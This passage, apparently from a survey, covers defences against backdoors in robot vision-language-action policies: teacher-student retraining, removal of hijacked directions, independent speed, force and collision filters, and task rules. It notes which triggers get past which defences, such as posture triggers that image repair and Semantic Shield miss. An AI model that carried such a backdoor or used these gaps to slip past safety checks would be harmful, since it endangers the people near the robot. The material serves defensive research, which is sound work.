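The method uses two copies of the suspect policy, a fixed teacher and a student that is trained. The researchers set up the same simulated scene twice, once with the trigger and once without. The teacher receives only the trigger-free image, so it behaves normally, and its movements control the arm in both scenes. At each moment, the two scenes therefore produce images that differ only in the trigger and its effects. The student learns to respond to both images with the teacher's normal movement.

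Let $o$ be the image without the trigger, $\tilde o$ the image with it, and $u$ the instruction. With $\pi$ as the teacher and $\pi_\psi$ as the student, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term preserves the robot's ordinary skill, and the second teaches it to ignore the trigger.

| Attack | Task success with the trigger: before / after | Task success without the trigger: before / after |
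|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0% / 92.2% | 94.0% / 91.8% |
| GoBA | 0.4% / 94.8% | 95.0% / 94.6% |
| DropVLA | 0% / 95.5% | 94.0% / 94.4% |

For this repair, the owner needs images containing the trigger, as with the similar repair tested in BALD. A TMT alarm indicates that something is wrong but not which object caused it. The owner could remove objects one at a time until the alarms stopped, which would work for a toxic box but might take a long time in a cluttered kitchen. Recreating identical scenes would also be much harder with a physical arm than in a simulator. The researchers call these results preliminary and did not test whether the repaired robot also ignored similar triggers, such as a larger box.

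TrustVLA might supply some of the missing images. When it repairs a picture, it produces one version with the suspected trigger and one without, the kind of pair the retraining needs. Nobody has tested this combination, and it could help only with triggers TrustVLA can find.

For image classifiers, a defender can sometimes construct a substitute for the trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches, for each possible class, for an image change that makes the model assign pictures to that class. Training a model to ignore the change it found cut one attack's success rate from 98.5% to 7.6%. A robot policy has no short list of classes to search, so a defender would first have to guess what the attacker wanted the arm to do.

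Another method, from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), does not use triggers. It briefly fine-tunes a suspect VLM on 64 clean examples to get a roughly clean version for comparison, then removes the directions in the model that the backdoor appears to have taken over. This worked on models that caption pictures and answer questions about them, where ordinary clean fine-tuning often failed. It is not known whether the method would preserve a robot's ability to control its movements.

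### Triggers that aren't in the picture

Bera and TrustVLA repair images, so neither can remove a trigger that consists of an unusual joint angle, rough ground or a sequence of past moves. *State Backdoor* reports a similar problem with Semantic Shield, a defence that directs a model's visual attention towards meaningful parts of the picture. Semantic Shield lowered the attack's average success rate only from 90.0% to 89.7%, because the trigger was the arm's starting position.

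TrustVLA might still detect abnormal activity caused by a posture. It would then find no region to repair and would stop the robot, which is safer than carrying on. TMT has a better chance in principle because it examines everything that enters the main network, including joint positions if the model receives them there. Neither defense has been tested on a posture trigger.

A detector for bodily triggers would also have to tolerate a lot of normal variation. If it were trained on flat floors, it could raise false alarms on gravel paths. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to build a monitor that can tell their *STEPTRIGGER* patch from harmless rough ground.

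All three defences also need access to the model's internals. An owner who controls a robot through a commercial model's online interface usually doesn't have this access. In TrojanRobot, the hidden rule wasn't in the robot's own models. Checking each command with a second LLM doesn't require access to the internals, but it suits simple commands better than hundreds of small arm movements.

### Speed and force limits

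A robot can also have safety systems that limit its movements regardless of their cause. Industrial robots have long had such systems. According to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, the current standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, now includes the rules for robots that work alongside people. One method, speed and separation monitoring, makes the robot slow down or stop as a person approaches. Another, power and force limiting, allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can push or hit.

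These limits don't depend on finding the trigger. If a yellow CD or a rare word makes a robot arm swing towards someone, a force limit can reduce the injury just as it would if a programming mistake had caused the movement. It helps much less if the arm is holding a knife, because a blade can cut with little force.

The limits must be outside the control of both the backdoored model and the attacker. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of the companion standard for robots, lists new requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. These are relevant because the dishonest contractor in TrojanRobot might also be able to change a speed limit.

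ISO 10218-2 would not cover many of the robots in backdoor experiments if people used them at home or in public. The standard excludes consumer products, healthcare, and service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025). Other rules may apply to those robots, but an owner can't assume that a household arm has the same protections as a factory arm.

For robots that move around, software can enforce a safe distance. Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, build a map of nearby obstacles from the robot's own sensors and correct any command that would cause a collision. Let $h$ be a quantity that is positive in free space and zero at the edge of an obstacle. A filter of this type allows only movements that satisfy

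$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ were simply the distance in metres and $\alpha$ were 1 per second, the robot could approach a person at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 20 centimetres. The guarantee holds if the robot follows the corrected speeds accurately, and the obstacle map obviously has to include the person. Such a filter could stop a robot dog before it reached someone, even if a backdoored planner had chosen that person as its destination.

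An arm is harder to protect this way because it has to touch things to do its job. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) solves this by using the VLA's attention to find the object it is aiming for, then treating other objects as obstacles. This is risky if the model is backdoored, because a trigger that shifts its attention to the wrong object may cause the filter to allow the arm to touch that object. A safer design would use a separate vision system to identify the permitted object from the user's instruction.

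Even an independent filter can't detect a wrong movement if the movement is gentle. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, point out that an arm can insert a battery backwards or put an object in the wrong container without exceeding any joint, torque or force limit. They tested ACT, a policy with no language model, but the same applies to a VLA.

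Preventing that kind of harm takes rules about the task. For example, a pharmacy robot could scan each packet before releasing it. A rule that kept the gripper closed until its load rested on a surface might prevent the falls that DropVLA causes. Neither rule requires knowing the trigger, but someone has to anticipate each mistake and give the robot a sensor that can detect it.
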